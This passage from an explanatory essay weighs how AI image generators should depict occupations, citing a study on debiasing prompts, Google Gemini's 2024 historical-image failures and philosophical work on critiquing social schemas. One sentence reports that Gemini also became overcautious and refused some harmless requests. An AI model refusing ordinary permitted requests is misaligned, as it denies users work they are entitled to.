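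People's guesses can correlate strongly with the truth and still exaggerate differences. Suppose women make up 80%, 60% and 40% of the workers in three jobs, and people guess 95%, 65% and 35%. The correlation is perfect, but the guesses put the gap between the first and last job at 60 points when it is really 40.

The psychologists Lin Bian and Andrei Cimpian made a different objection in their reply to Jussim, arguing that most stereotypes are generic beliefs and not estimates of percentages. Someone may guess correctly how many women work as engineers while also thinking that women just aren't engineers, and a survey that measures only the percentage estimate will miss the second belief.

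The answer also depends on what counts as the truth. In Gelpí and colleagues' market game, deciders formed a stereotype that was accurate about how the two groups behaved but exaggerated the difference in their skills. Other stereotypes, such as the belief that working women are younger than working men, are wrong even about present conditions.

A stereotype that passes every test can still have different causes. Suppose three schools each find that mothers answer 80% of their calls. In the first, the parents have discussed it and the mothers prefer to be the contact. In the second, most of the fathers work at a factory that bans phones. In the third, the office has called mothers first for twenty years, and families have arranged their jobs around it. The figure is equally accurate in all three, but changing the office's habits would probably alter it much only in the third. Coate and Loury's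 employers were in the third school's position when they correctly believed that 20% of purples were qualified.

Jussim need not disagree, since a belief about a difference can be accurate whatever caused the difference. It is a mistake to treat accuracy as evidence that a pattern is natural, or that a model that reproduces the pattern only reflects it. Haslanger adds that descriptions of social life help produce the facts they describe. For instance, a government's definition of "refugee" affects what happens to the people it includes or excludes. She therefore thinks it fair to judge such a definition by its effects as well as by the facts it captures.

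### What a model could show instead

A developer still has to decide what a model should produce when someone asks for pictures of an engineer. Suppose that 20% of a country's engineers are women, up from 10% ten years ago. The table compares four policies for a set of ten pictures.

| Policy | Women in ten pictures | Main argument for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current proportions | 2 | Matches the workforce | Keeps showing people the existing pattern |
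| Equal proportions | 5 | Supports neither expectation | Can suggest that the gap has closed |
| Mostly counter-stereotypical | 8 | Pushes hardest against the stereotype | Misinforms anyone who treats the pictures as a record |
| Current proportions, with the figure and its cause | 2, with a caption | Tells people that the pattern has a history | The cause may be unknown or disputed |

Matching current proportions is less neutral than it looks, because the developer must still choose a country and a year. A model with ten-year-old data would show women as one in ten engineers, as if that were still the current share. Many users also want only one picture, and if the model always draws the most likely engineer, none of them will see a woman.

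Equal proportions avoid this, but they mislead anyone who wants to know what engineering is like. A user who has seen many balanced pictures of engineering firms might also think that women face no obstacles there, and blame the women who leave.

Counter-stereotypical examples can change whom people expect to do an unfamiliar job, as Vlasceanu and Amodio found with wig makers and candle makers. But writers in Baumler and Daumé's study overrode many of the counter-stereotypical suggestions for familiar roles such as president. Someone who notices that a model portrays nearly every engineer as a woman may also stop trusting it about other things.

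The figure and its cause are easier to add to text than to pictures, but researchers often don't know the cause. They disagree about how much of the gap in engineering comes from discrimination, schooling, family duties or preference. A chatbot that confidently named one of these would replace a misleading suggestion with an unsupported claim. It could instead give the figure with its date and country, say how it has changed, and explain which causes have evidence behind them. The share doubled in ten years, which is good evidence against a fixed nature even while the causes are disputed.

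Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, tried to find out which pictures people want. They gave three image generators 100 short requests, such as "a photo of a manager". GPT-4o then rewrote the requests to ask for more variety, and the generators made a second set of pictures. GPT-4o also scored each picture against a checklist of possible stereotypes in features such as age, clothing and background. Two of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with about 88% of its judgements. Pictures of occupations showed a stereotype on an average of 35% of the checklist items before the rewriting and 11% after.

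Much of the improvement was in the surroundings. A request for a CEO now produced a varied group around a conference table, but every dietitian was still a woman. Some of the new pictures also matched the request less well. Those for "a felon" hardly seemed to show a felon, and those for "a Bangladeshi person" often showed offices and city streets instead of markets and villages, which avoided one cliché but made the place less recognisable.

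Barve and colleagues then showed 17 people in the United States the original and new pictures for nine requests each. Participants preferred the new pictures in 72 of the 153 comparisons and the original ones in 66, and were undecided in the other 15. Many said they wanted diversity but chose pictures that looked familiar. One participant thought the original pictures of "a beautiful person", mostly white women, matched expectations, but preferred the more varied set after seeing it. The sample is far too small to show what the public wants, and preferences don't show which pictures would change people's beliefs. But the near-even split suggests that users' choices alone would not give developers clear guidance.

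A developer that applies one policy to every request can get some of them wrong. In February 2024, when users asked Google's chatbot Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, some of the results showed Black and Asian people in uniform. Gemini also drew popes and American founding fathers who were not white men. Google stopped it from making pictures of people three weeks after introducing the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

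The aim was reasonable for a request such as "someone walking a dog", which leaves open who the person is, but not for a request for German soldiers of 1943. The failure shows that the right policy depends on what the user is asking for, not that varied pictures are a mistake in general. A question about the present workforce calls for the actual figure, while an open request for a picture leaves room for variety. Advice to an individual, such as a salary target, is a third case, because the group's average may be what the person is trying to escape.

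Developers' published rules don't fully resolve this. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI said its models should give the same type of response about different demographic groups unless the context justifies a difference. It is unclear whether a real imbalance in who holds a job would justify one. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order that cited the altered historical pictures and directed federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Such a rule clearly applies to the German soldiers, but how it applies to the engineer is much less clear, since all the policies in the table except the last can mislead someone without stating anything false.

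### Who may decide which schemas are faulty

Choosing among these policies means judging which expectations deserve correction, and a critic who grew up with a schema may not notice what is wrong with it. Haslanger answers that people can discover such faults together, through what the women's movement of the 1970s called consciousness raising. They don't need a complete theory of justice first, just as nobody needs one to know that slavery was wrong.

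The process often begins with what the political scientist Jane Mansbridge calls a "gut refusal" to go along with a practice. By itself this may be no more than a whine. To learn whether the trouble is personal or shared by people like them, the person has to compare experiences with others in the same position, preferably somewhere that members of the dominant group can't keep correcting them. The group then forms a hypothesis about the cause and tests it against the best available social science. If the hypothesis holds up, the group can claim the practice is unjust.

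Haslanger's example is a high school in Maryland where boys circulated a list that scored girls' looks from 5.5 to 9.4, to two decimal places. The school gave one boy detention and considered the matter closed. Some of the girls texted one another, and forty went to the main office the next day to protest. The school then held a two-and-a-half-hour discussion in which girls described the list along with earlier harassment and abuse. The list had looked like one boy's bad behaviour but turned out to be part of a shared practice. The boy responsible said afterwards that making it hadn't seemed so terrible in a culture where such talk was normal.

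Groups sometimes need new words for their experiences. The Combahee River Collective, a group of Black feminists who began meeting in 1974, found that people had considered them ugly because they considered them smart. The group coined the word "smart-ugly" for this experience. A language model trained on text from before they met could have learned the stereotype but not the word.

The philosopher Robin Celikates gives critics a more modest role. He thinks they should mainly remove the barriers that stop people from questioning their own practices, and let them reach their own conclusions. Haslanger agrees that removing barriers is important but thinks the group's inquiry can also justify the claim that a particular practice is wrong. Even a justified claim is only one consideration in a political decision. Other groups may have justified claims that conflict with it, and some justified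 claims will not prevail.

One objection is that anyone can follow these steps. Scott-Stevenson (2022), in *Haslanger's Method for (Un)Warranted Ideology Critique*, shows that some anti-feminist groups already follow them closely. Their members start from feelings of humiliation, compare experiences in online forums and conclude that feminism is the cause. They also cite research. The men's rights author Warren Farrell, for example, uses a University of Michigan study to argue that men work 61 hours a week and women 56, including housework. Members come away with a new view of the world and a demand for change.

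Haslanger anticipated part of this. She says that the awakening of neo-Nazis and opponents of vaccination rests on false claims, and that nobody has to honour a demand based on claims that the evidence refutes. But this makes her argument depend mostly on the testing step, and she admits in a footnote that the argument is seriously incomplete without criteria for objectivity. Scott-Stevenson proposes taking these criteria from the philosopher Helen Longino, who holds that a scientific community is objective when its members are diverse and criticise one another effectively. But he points out that if the group's claim is justified only when such a community supports it, authority has passed from the people affected to the scientists.

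This is a smaller loss than he suggests. Scientists can test whether a list or a hiring rule harms a group, but they may not think to study it until someone complains, and evidence of harm doesn't determine what a school or an employer owes the people harmed. The affected group still has a role in raising the complaint and in deciding what is owed.

A company that sets a chatbot's defaults fits none of these roles well. Its staff may not belong to the groups concerned, and users usually can't tell which policy produced a picture. Stahl suggests that a shared outlook is ideological to the extent that its rules prevent people from revising it. In some conversations, people can dispute a claim about someone's race but not whether race is a sensible category to use, while in others everyone accepts that certain findings would be a reason to drop the category. By that test, a developer should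 worry about whether 20% or 50% of the engineers in its pictures are women, but should also make sure that users can learn what the default is, object to it, and get it changed if the evidence supports them.
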